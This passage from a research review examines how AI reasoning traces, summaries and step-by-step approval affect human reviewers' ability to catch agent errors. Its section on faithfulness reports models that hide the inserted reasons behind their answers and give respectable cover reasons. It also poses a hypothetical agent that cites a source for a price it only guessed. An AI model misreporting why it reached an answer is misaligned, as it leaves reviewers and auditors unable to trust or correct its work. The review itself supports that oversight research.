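The result still conflicts with the three studies in the 2022 review that found improvements on both measures. The difference may be due to how much work it takes to see the error. Wright and colleagues' participants could compare one stated reason with one message from the commander. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants had to check several conditions against the scores of two vehicles, and had at most 30 seconds per mission.

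Another experiment from the same research group suggests that the extra information mainly helps people judge advice rather than solve the task themselves. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found that added information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though people seemed to examine it more closely without one. They had expected it to be most useful to people who received no recommendation.

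### Does it help to show uncertainty?

The evidence on showing uncertainty, the last part of the SAT model, is mixed. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better as transparency increased, but the interface seemed to become less usable when it showed uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further, which may be desirable if the agent is often wrong.

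*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested the effect of showing people the automation's confidence separately from the effect of showing them other information about its advice. Only the other information made people more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4o's calibrated probabilities did help people.

A confidence score for the whole answer is also less specific than the uncertainty in the museum example. The parent would know which price to look up after reading "child price assumed", but not after reading "80% confident".

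### Where to put the extra information

In two of the nuclear plant experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, information about the automation appeared beside the plant components it controlled or was announced aloud. Licensed operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported less workload. In a third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant, and information about its activity appeared on separate displays. Operators with these displays detected fewer problems and checked the plant's state less often than those without them.

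Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the new displays drew their attention away from the plant. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the separate displays may not be the only cause. If they are, a long trace in its own window could do similar harm by distracting the reviewer from the result and its sources.

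When extra detail is optional, people may not look at it. In one part of each experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose between the basic and fuller displays for each mission. The fuller display appeared immediately and added little clutter, but participants chose it for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Thirty-three of the 161 participants never chose it.

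Participants chose the fuller display more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than always having either display. This suggests a risk with drill-down displays, since a parent who thinks the question looks easy might not press the button that shows the guessed child price.

### From operators to reviewers of AI text

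Even the fullest displays in these experiments are closer to a short list of reasons and assumptions than to a full trace. Engineers chose a few facts and gave each a fixed place on the screen. When "more transparency" helped, it was usually because the display added facts directly relevant to the decision. The results therefore support adding the line "Child price not found, so assumed $16" to the museum answer much more than they support adding the three hundred lines of log that contain it.

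The simulated tasks also suited the displays unusually well. Tatasciore and colleagues wrote the mistakes into their program, so they were able to build a chart that showed each one. A developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't have that advantage. The agent may misread a page, choose the wrong museum or skip a necessary search, and no fixed chart can show all of these mistakes.

Participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments also had time to learn the displays. They watched training presentations, completed 20 practice missions, and learned after every mission whether they had been right. In the second experiment, the fuller display gave no advantage in the first 50 missions. By the last 50, its users decided faster and were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones than users of the basic display.

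This fits the 20-step model, in which extra steps are harmful because of the time needed to get oriented. Practice with a fixed layout should reduce that time to almost nothing. Practice should help less with free text, because the important sentence may be in a different place and in different words each time. The robot study, in which extra text increased workload, is consistent with this, although it is only one study.

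The simulator agents, too, were often wrong (in 20% to 38% of cases in the three vehicle tasks with known error rates), so participants had good reason to check. A reviewer of a more reliable system may stop checking after a long run of good results, even if the display explains them well.

Reviewers of AI text have some advantages over the operators in these experiments. Most don't have to watch camera feeds while they read, and an auditor can spend an hour on a trace that would overwhelm an operator with 30 seconds to read it. The operators' poor results under time pressure may therefore overstate how much a long trace would hinder an auditor.

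The simulator displays should carry over best to agents that do the same bounded job many times. An agent that pays invoices, for example, could always show the amount, the recipient, the source document for each and the expected account balance. A reviewer could learn that layout in a day. For an open-ended request, nobody can design the layout in advance, so a language model would probably have to select what to show.

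## Experiments that vary how much reasoning text is shown

Reasoning text is very different from the simulator displays. A language model writes it, it can be thousands of words long, and no engineer decides in advance which facts it will contain. Most experiments that test its effect on reviewers date from 2025 and 2026.

Earlier research had already found that showing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports several experiments, with several thousand participants in total, in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. When the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, those who saw the calculation were less likely to correct the error. The researchers suspected information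 overload, since people with more numbers to read might not notice what was odd about the apartment. In a later, unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, they found that the most detailed display had the worst results on several measures. However, the participants saw numerical weights, which are very different from pages of prose.

### Answer, summary or full trace

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues compared three amounts of reasoning text in *Explaining Too Much?* (2026). Their analysis covers 559 people recruited online, who each answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. An AI chat window appeared beside each question. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per question and could ask it anything else before giving their own answer.

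One group saw only the AI's answer. A second saw the answer and a short summary of the AI's reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning text first and had to press a button to see the answer.

Fernandes and colleagues picked the ten questions so that the AI answered five correctly. Someone who copied every AI answer would therefore score 5, and to score higher they would have to reject some of the wrong answers.

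| Measure | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Average length of session | 43 min | 59 min | 51 min |

People who saw the full trace got about 0.7 fewer questions right than people who saw only the answer. That difference is more than half of the answer-only group's advantage over copying the AI. Both kinds of reasoning text raised trust. The small differences in workload were not statistically significant.

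Participants overestimated their own scores most when they saw the full trace, because they scored lower than the other groups and didn't notice. Their estimates were almost the same in all three groups, and so was their confidence in individual answers.

None of the displays gave people a good sense of when they were wrong. In every group, average confidence on a 100-point scale was only about five or six points higher on questions people got right than on those they got wrong.

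Fernandes and colleagues suggest that fluent text is the cause. Psychologists have found that people tend to think they understand a subject when an explanation of it is easy to read. In this experiment, people who found the chat more interesting and enjoyable overestimated their scores more, and trust no longer predicted overestimation once the analysis accounted for enjoyment. But participants rated their enjoyment after the test, so believing they had done well may have led some to rate the chat more highly. Enjoyment was also equally high with summaries and full traces, so it can't explain why scores fell only with full traces.

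### What else differed between the groups

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced the answers and summaries for the first two groups. Its full reasoning text isn't available, so Fernandes and colleagues took the third group's full traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model whose complete reasoning can be read.

The experiment used questions on which the two models scored the same, to try to make the comparison fair. But participants could also ask follow-up questions, and the matching did not cover the replies to those. The full-trace group sent theirs to the smaller model, which may have given worse replies even though its first answers were as good.

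The other difference is that participants had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that hiding the answer should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would mean that the experiment understates the harm done by full traces. Hiding it could also have exaggerated that harm, because anyone who didn't press the button went without an answer that was right half the time, and anyone who formed an opinion from a long, wandering trace may have stuck to it.

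Comparing the answer alone with the summary avoids both problems, because both groups saw output from the same model and neither had to press a button. Scores were practically identical, but trust was higher with the summary. The summary group's sessions took 16 minutes longer, partly because only that group had to rate the reasoning after each question.

The experiment gives fairly strong evidence that summaries can raise trust without making people more accurate. Its evidence that full traces lower accuracy is weaker, because the trace, the model and the button all changed together.

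### Did the long traces overload people?

Participants who read the full traces reported no more workload than the other groups and finished eight minutes sooner than those who read summaries, so the traces don't seem to have overloaded them by making the task harder or slower. When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had used the chatbot, only 10% of the full-trace group described the text as a burden. About 35% of that group said they had mostly relied on the AI for answers, compared with 28% of the summary group.

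One explanation is that many people skimmed. Someone who gives up on a long trace after a few lines won't report much effort and won't find the error. This would still be overload in a broad sense, since the reader misses the useful line among the rest, but a workload questionnaire wouldn't detect it.

Fernandes and colleagues' result seems to fit quite well with Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of overreliance as a choice about effort, though Fernandes and colleagues present it as evidence against that account. Checking a long trace of a logic puzzle may take more work than solving the puzzle, so people have little reason to read the trace closely.

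Skimming would also explain why another experiment found a large difference in workload. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people to read and rate reasoning text, so participants could not easily skip it. Each participant saw five questions with the AI's answers and one kind of reasoning text, and 25 people saw each kind. The raw text came from DeepSeek R1, a model that reveals its full reasoning. Participants rated the raw text 4.65 for mental demand and 4.58 for frustration, compared with 2.87 and 2.04 for summaries of under 100 words. They also found the summaries much easier to follow.

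These are only ratings, and nobody had to find an error. Still, the two experiments together suggest that full traces tire people who have to read them, and that people often skip them when reading is optional.

People who look for errors in long traces do complain of overload. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who examined a flawed trace, identified the wrong steps and tried to work out their causes. Several called the text too long and repetitive. Four could not connect conclusions to their premises because the model had revised earlier steps. This is close to the orientation cost in the 20-step model. The survey was small, though, and was meant to guide the design of a tool for this problem.

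### A short explanation can do more damage than a long document

Reasoning text that sounds good can persuade a reader to accept a wrong answer, even when the reader has plenty of time and understands every sentence. An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) helps to separate this harm from overload, because the shortest task for the reader was the riskiest.

In one experiment, 162 people each judged 15 answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each participant had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an AI-written explanation of the answer.

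Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%). This is a case where accuracy hides a large change, because people with the AI explanation accepted 86.5% of answers, compared with 71.5% of people with the article. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of errors that each group found follows approximately from these averages:

$$\text{errors found} = \frac{0.3 + \text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{0.6}$$

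The false alarm rate follows in a similar way. The last column shows sensitivity (d′).

| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Workload (0 to 20) | Errors found | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 11.6 | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 9.7 | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 9.5 | 40% | 2% | 1.8 |

People who read the full article took the longest and had the highest workload, yet they found almost twice as many errors as people who read the explanation, so overload can't account for the difference. The d′ values are also similar, and people who read the explanation rejected very few answers of any kind, which suggests that it mostly made them less suspicious.

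Participants who saw the explanation trusted the AI that produced the answers more than participants who saw the article did (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1). They didn't trust the explanation more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs.

Two details of the experiment made the explanation unusually persuasive. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify the answer it received, although some of its explanations still pointed out that a wrong answer was wrong. They also told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct and explain its assessment, so participants had some reason to treat a biased argument as an independent check.

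The effect of the aids also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as a location, the choice of aid made no clear difference to accuracy. For answers that combined information from several parts of the article, people shown the AI explanation were less accurate than people shown the full text. A plausible summary of an article's main finding is harder to check than an answer like "Scotland", which a reviewer can verify with almost any aid.

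In the museum example, the full article is like the ticket page, and the explanation is like a paragraph defending the $40 saving. The paragraph is quicker to read, but the parent who opens the ticket page can see that it lists no child price.

### When the reviewer cannot check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested people who had no articles to check answers against. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

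Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five displays: the answer alone, the full reasoning text, a summary of that text, and two kinds of explanation that a model wrote afterwards. One kind argued that the answer was right, and the other gave arguments for and against it.

The table converts their acceptance rates into errors found and false alarms.

| Display | Errors found | False alarm rate | d′ |
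|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Summary of reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% | 0.4 |
| Full trace | 46% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments for the answer persuade people to accept AI answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Their results for full traces don't support this very well. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer (75% compared with 60%), and both groups accepted 54% of wrong answers, so the full trace improved people's judgement. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about four points.

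People found the most errors when shown two-sided arguments. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a seven-point gap between two displays. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with both two-sided arguments and full traces. The two-sided format looks promising because it makes people consider reasons to reject an answer, but this experiment is too small to show that it works better than a trace.

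Which display looks best also depends on the AI's error rate, and half of its answers in this experiment were wrong. If 95% had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy would have been about 74% with the full trace, 67% with two-sided arguments and 60% with the answer alone. People would probably accept more answers from a more accurate AI, so these figures only illustrate the effect of the error rate.

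When participants said a full trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they said it hadn't. They were more accurate when the trace had not seemed helpful (67%) than when it had (56%), so a confusing trace may be a useful warning. Summaries seem to remove this warning, because accuracy was about the same whether participants found the summary helpful (57%) or not (58%).

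In a small experiment reported in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust someone or something, with and without step-by-step explanations from a language model. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. But accuracy should rise if explanations are mostly right and people follow them, so the result doesn't show that anyone became better at noticing a wrong explanation.

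### Timing and tone

Developers can also change when reasoning text appears. In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with 68 people who used an AI to help verify factual claims. The reasoning appeared either immediately, after a delay, or only when the participant asked for it. The timing made no significant difference to trust, confidence or willingness to take the AI's advice.

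People were more likely to take the advice when the reasoning was correct, which suggests that they read at least some of it. They were also more likely to take it when the reasoning was worded confidently, and less likely when it expressed uncertainty.

The sensitivity to wording is a concern because a model can sound certain when it is wrong. If the museum agent wrote "Child tickets are definitely $16", the parent might be less likely to look for the source. Expressions of doubt would help only if the model used them mainly where it was likely to be wrong.

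With 68 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of timing. It also doesn't show whether drill-down displays work for longer traces, where readers who ask for more detail get far more text.

### Format matters even when the trace is short

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out reasoning. They had GPT-5 answer arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in each format, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning traces. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, tried to identify the faulty step or say there was none.

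| Format | Errors located | False alarm rate | Overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought (steps in order) | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved one after another | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common of several chains, with an agreement score | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, followed by its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

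The plainest step-by-step format did best on both measures. Plans were the most popular format, but participants located far fewer errors in them. Participants most often named the subproblem format as the best for locating errors and for evaluating reasoning critically, but it had the highest rate of false alarms. Usability ratings similarly did not match the errors found in the convoy experiment with RoboLeader.

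Readers may not learn what they most need to know from visible structure. Lim and colleagues also asked participants where the reasoning changed direction and which step led most directly to the answer. Compared with participants shown plain chains, those shown plans and templates noticed changes of direction slightly more often but agreed less about the key step. Readers shown a plan must also compare it with the steps the model took, which could make an error harder to locate.

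The exact percentages are unreliable. Each participant judged each format only once in the error task, and only some of those traces had errors. The gap in false alarms between plain chains and subproblems could therefore be due to about three people's answers. Lim and colleagues also planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, subproblems and templates, so the errors didn't come from the same problems in every format.

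Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, one after another. Anyone who had just read a correct version could find a planted error by comparing the two, which a real reviewer usually can't do. This likely contributed to the high detection rates.

The most important detail for the question of quantity is that the traces averaged only 3.8 steps, so nobody had to search through hundreds of lines. The experiment shows that rearranging a short argument can affect how well people check it. At 200 steps, a plain chain might be much worse than a well-organised plan.

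### Organising a long trace

Structure is more useful when the text is long. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used another model to divide raw reasoning text from DeepSeek R1 into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Readers used a drill-down display, which showed a one-sentence summary of each phase and let them click through to smaller parts and then to the original text. One version arranged the phases as blocks that filled the screen, and the other as a timeline.

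Eighteen people each used both versions and the raw text, with a different problem each time. Afterwards they wrote better descriptions of the model's strategy with either version than with the raw text (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1). They also rated their workload lower (a median of 12.5 out of 100 for the blocks, compared with 20.5 for the raw text). The time they took did not differ significantly.

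The largest improvement was on a question about what share of its reasoning the model had spent checking its work. Readers of the raw text were typically off by about 15 percentage points, while users of either version of RETRACE were almost exactly right. This isn't a fair test of understanding, because RETRACE displayed the figure on screen, but it does show that the share is hard to judge from the raw text. In one trace, the model spent about 65% of the steps rechecking and refining a simple sum about someone selling clips to friends, and people who read all of it still had little idea of the proportion.

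A better understanding of the trace didn't lead to better judgements of the answer. Participants correctly judged whether the answer was right in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 17 of 18 with the blocks and 16 of 18 with the timeline. The problems were easy enough to solve without help, so there was almost no room for improvement. Felder and colleagues have shown that a drill-down display can make a long trace easier to understand, but it is still unknown whether it helps people find errors they would otherwise miss.

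A phase summary can leave out the line that matters. If it described the museum agent's fourth step as "found the ticket prices", the parent would have no reason to click through to the original text.

### Reasoning text may not show how the model reached its answer

Reasoning text may not accurately record the work behind an answer, although this section has so far assumed that it does. Researchers call reasoning text *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A model can write a tidy derivation that leaves out something that influenced the answer, or that doesn't support the answer at all.

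Experiments on problems that a computer can check exactly give a sense of how much a model's reasoning text can diverge from its answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on artificial arithmetic word problems. Because they generated the problems themselves, they knew which quantities each step should use, and a program could check every line.

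On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of right answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and no errors of form but used the wrong quantities, an error that a skimming reader would likely miss.

The researchers also trained models on reasoning text borrowed from unrelated problems. Those models still answered 82% of ordinary problems correctly, mostly the shorter ones, but never wrote a valid derivation. A right answer can evidently accompany reasoning that makes no sense to a reader. But these were tiny models on artificial problems, and Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model may reason usefully inside even when its trace is invalid. Their test also measures whether the text supports the answer, not whether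 the text is faithful.

Reasoning text can affect a model's answers. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models to measure the effect on their answers. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a thought about avoiding Einstein. Across 50 such questions, the models normally included the expected item more than 99% of the time. After an insertion, they included it between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason given.

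Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the inserted reason was extreme (hatred of humans), the three models mentioned it in only 1%, 5% and 18% of their replies. They usually gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting to cover more fields of science. The models mentioned milder inserted reasons more often, and one model did so 71% of the time.

Explanations written after the answer are especially weak evidence of how a model reached it. The original reasoning text is better evidence because it at least influences the answer, but it may be incomplete, and a summary of it may be even less complete.

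Whether the stated reasoning matches what happened inside the model matters less to users than to auditors, as Fok and Weld's argument about verification implies. The parent who reads "child price not found, so assume $16" has a good reason to look up the price either way. An auditor who wants to know why the agent guessed, or whether it will guess again, has to be more careful, because the stated reason may not be the real one.

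Unfaithful text that looks clean can mislead even the parent. The agent could write "child price: $16, from the ticket page" when no page it opened contained that price, and the parent could discover the error only by comparing the sentence with the page itself. A reviewer may also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer after finding an invalid step in the reasoning.

The case for showing reasoning text is strongest when the text points to something outside the model that the reviewer can check. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given the relevant paragraphs of the source were far better at catching errors than people given an argument, and took only about eight seconds longer per answer.

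## Experiments in which people check the steps one by one

Most people in the reasoning-text experiments could skip the text, and many probably did. Developers can make skipping harder by requiring the reviewer to act at each step. For example, the museum agent could stop after looking up the prices and wait for the parent to confirm each one. The parent would then see the $16 price before the agent adds it to the total.

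### Claims split into sub-facts

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), He, Hemmer and colleagues asked 233 people to decide whether ten claims were true or false. Each claim combined three sub-facts. One claim was true only if a trade agreement called GATS is a treaty, extends the world trading system to services, and includes every member of the World Trade Organization.

An AI system split each claim into its sub-facts, retrieved three Wikipedia documents for each, judged the sub-facts and combined the results. Its final advice was right on seven of the ten claims. Participants first answered on their own, using the documents, then saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer.

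There were four groups of 54 to 62 people:

- **No steps:** participants saw all the documents on one page, then only the AI's final advice.
- **Steps shown:** the advice also came with the sub-facts and the AI's answer to each.
- **Steps worked through:** participants judged each sub-fact themselves before they saw the same advice and steps.
- **Documents rated:** participants worked through the steps and also rated how useful each document was.

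The last three columns below come from the results for individual claims, with each rejection of the AI's advice counted as a reported error.

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Errors found | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 71% | 80% | 34% | 14% | 0.7 |
| Steps shown | 67% | 83% | 24% | 14% | 0.4 |
| Steps worked through | 66% | 75% | 34% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Documents rated | 62% | 72% | 32% | 26% | 0.2 |

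The group that saw no steps was significantly more accurate than each of the others, but only about as accurate as the AI alone (70%). People agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw its steps. He and colleagues call this increase significant, but they list pairwise differences only between the first two groups and the last two. Working through the steps clearly lowered agreement. Rating the documents was more mentally demanding than the task in any other group, and more frustrating than seeing no steps.

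### Does it help when the advice is wrong?

He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. Only three of the ten claims test this. For each one, the table shows the share of people who gave the right final answer.

| Claim | No steps | Steps shown | Steps worked through | Documents rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel and train company (true, AI said false) | 33% | 15% | 15% | 28% |
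| A species of moth (false, AI said true) | 9% | 8% | 26% | 25% |
| A group of emigrants (false, AI said true) | 59% | 50% | 63% | 44% |
| Average | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |

People who worked through the steps did better than people who only saw them, but no better than people who saw no steps. Working through the steps seems to have offset the harm of showing them. The pattern was similar among people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. They kept their answer 73% of the time when they saw no steps, 47% when they only saw the steps, and 65% when they worked through them.

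Even this result depends heavily on single claims. Without the claim about the moth, working through the steps would look harmful compared with seeing no steps (39% against 46%). Without the claim about the hotel company, it would look helpful (44% against 34%). Sixteen people who worked through the steps got the moth claim right, compared with 5 who saw no steps. Three claims are too few to show how people respond to misleading advice in general.

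### More chances to find fault

The results for all ten claims suggest instead that working through the steps made people more inclined to answer "false". Their accuracy on the five true claims was lower than that of people who saw no steps (63% compared with 75%), but their accuracy on the five false claims was slightly higher (69% compared with 66%).

A claim with three parts is true only if every part is true, so a reviewer who wrongly doubts one part will reject the whole claim. People in the two groups that worked through the steps judged 73% of sub-facts correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would judge all three parts of a claim correctly about 39% of the time (0.73³). False alarms add up the same way in the 20-step model.

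Missing evidence made step-by-step checking less accurate for one true claim, about the military service of a Wampanoag chief. The documents could not settle one of its sub-facts, and accuracy was 80% with no steps but 50% when people worked through the steps. For a false claim with the same kind of gap, accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. People seem to have treated "not confirmed" as "false". That habit would help the parent in the museum case, where the missing price is the problem, but it leads people to reject correct answers when the evidence is merely incomplete.

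The study also does not test the main reason to expect a benefit from checking steps, which is that an early mistake can affect later steps. He and colleagues point out that their sub-facts were largely independent, whereas the museum agent's guess feeds into everything after it. Participants also judged the sub-facts before seeing the AI's answers, so they were doing the task themselves in pieces, which takes more work than checking someone else's answer.

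### People who judged the steps well

He and colleagues also split the people who had worked through the steps in half by how many sub-facts they had judged correctly. The better half judged 70% of the claims correctly, and the worse half 58%. The researchers take this as evidence that the workflow is effective when people consider the steps carefully.

But nobody assigned these people to judge the steps well. Those who did may have been better readers or more motivated, and would probably have scored higher in any group. People who judge the steps correctly will also usually judge the final answer correctly, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. The better half's score of 70% is no higher than the overall average of the no-steps group, and a fair comparison would be with the better half of that group. Among people who saw the steps, the better and worse halves were about equally good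 at keeping a right answer against wrong advice (56% and 55%). The better half scored higher mainly because they accepted right advice more often.

To show that careful checking causes better decisions, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to something that improves their checking, such as training. Asking people to rate the documents was an attempt at this, but those who rated them judged the sub-facts less accurately than those who didn't.

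The study offers only weak evidence about expertise. People who rated themselves more familiar with language models trusted the AI more and were slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.16, which barely passed the study's threshold for significance). Self-rated experience with fact-checking had no clear relationship with accuracy (−0.08). Each rating came from a single question, and neither measured knowledge of the subject under review, such as moths or trade law, so we can infer little from them about subject specialists.

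### Editing plans and approving actions

Agents more often ask people to approve a plan or an action than to judge a fact. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of approval with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks. About half of the participants could edit the agent's plan before the agent started. Separately, about half could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent proposed it. Three of the six plans had flaws.

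The table shows how often the agent ended with a correct result in three of the tasks and overall.

| Task | Problem | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | One step of the plan contained two transactions, so the agent made only one | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms | None in the plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good plan, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
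| All six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few of the currency plans but made a larger number of the alarm plans worse, although these had been fine. Approving actions helped with the trip task, where the mistake became visible only after the agent had begun, but more than three-quarters of the people who approved each action still got a wrong result. The overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

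People had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. On average, about 13% of those who could not edit plans said they did not trust the plan to work, whether it was flawed or correct. The plans were neat and covered most of what the task required, and one participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, because some led to the right result anyway. The currency flaw was also specific to this software, which could turn each main step into only one action.

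About a third of the runs with a good plan still ended in a wrong result, usually because the agent entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. A parent could reasonably have approved the museum agent's plan to "look up the child ticket price", and the agent would still have guessed later.

Involvement also had drawbacks that the success rates don't measure. People who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who could change a stage of the work were less confident in it. Involvement did not make people's trust more accurate, so there is no sign that their lower confidence tracked the agent's mistakes.

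### Taking part while the agent works

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for involving people in an agent's decisions as it makes them. They argue that those decisions are hard to see in the finished result. People who review a finished log, as in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, can find a mistake but can no longer stop the agent from building on it.

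PISTA is an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel. It pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it shows an explanation, the formula and the cells involved, and the user can ask questions or request a change. If the change affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original for comparison. In an early trial with eight people, very small steps disrupted their work and very large ones were hard to check, so PISTA bundles minor operations.

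Sixteen people then did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. They completed 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% with the other version. Together, the participants and the tool detected an average of 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the other version, but Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for that difference.

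PISTA's clearer benefits were in understanding and control. When asked, people explained what the agent had done in more detail after using PISTA. Their instructions averaged 13 words, compared with 28, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the result.

They also trusted PISTA more, and one participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work. Sabouri and colleagues call the added trust calibrated because it came from inspecting the steps. The results don't establish that it was calibrated, since trust rose while success hardly changed. The experiment also can't separate the effect of pausing from that of seeing the formulas, because the plain version neither paused nor showed them.

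An earlier system for data analysis gave users similar control. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes one version that showed users the whole plan to edit and another that worked through one subgoal at a time. The first stopped less often but gave users more to read at each stop. Both listed the AI's assumptions as separate items that users could change, so a parent could replace the $16 without searching for it in a paragraph.

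### Asking one good question

Assumptions also turned out to be a good subject for questions that reviewers must answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One kind of question asked them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked how the result would change if a key step were different.

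The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Asking both kinds of question seemed to add no benefit and may have done harm. Participants still thought the "what if" question was more helpful, which is another case of people preferring a display that helped them less.

This result is more encouraging than the one for rating documents, and the difference may be due to how much work each exercise required. Rating nine documents per claim is a lot of work, and most of it has nothing to do with the AI's mistake. A question about assumptions directs people to a likely source of error. However, Ghosh and colleagues' research questions cover overreliance but not underreliance, so people may simply have become more suspicious of every draft.

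### Where to stop the agent

Each stop takes time, but so does redoing work after a late discovery. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, turned this trade-off into a model that chooses the stopping points. Suppose the reviewer last approved the work at step *i* and next checks it at step *j*. If something is wrong, the reviewer goes through the steps in order until they reach the first mistake, at step *m*, and corrects it. The agent then redoes the work from there. With the same times for every step, the expected time to finish is

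$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{check}} + p\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\Big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + T^*(m-1)\Big]$$

Here *p* is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and *qₘ* is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*. T* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. A computer works backwards from the last step to find the set of stops that takes the least time overall.

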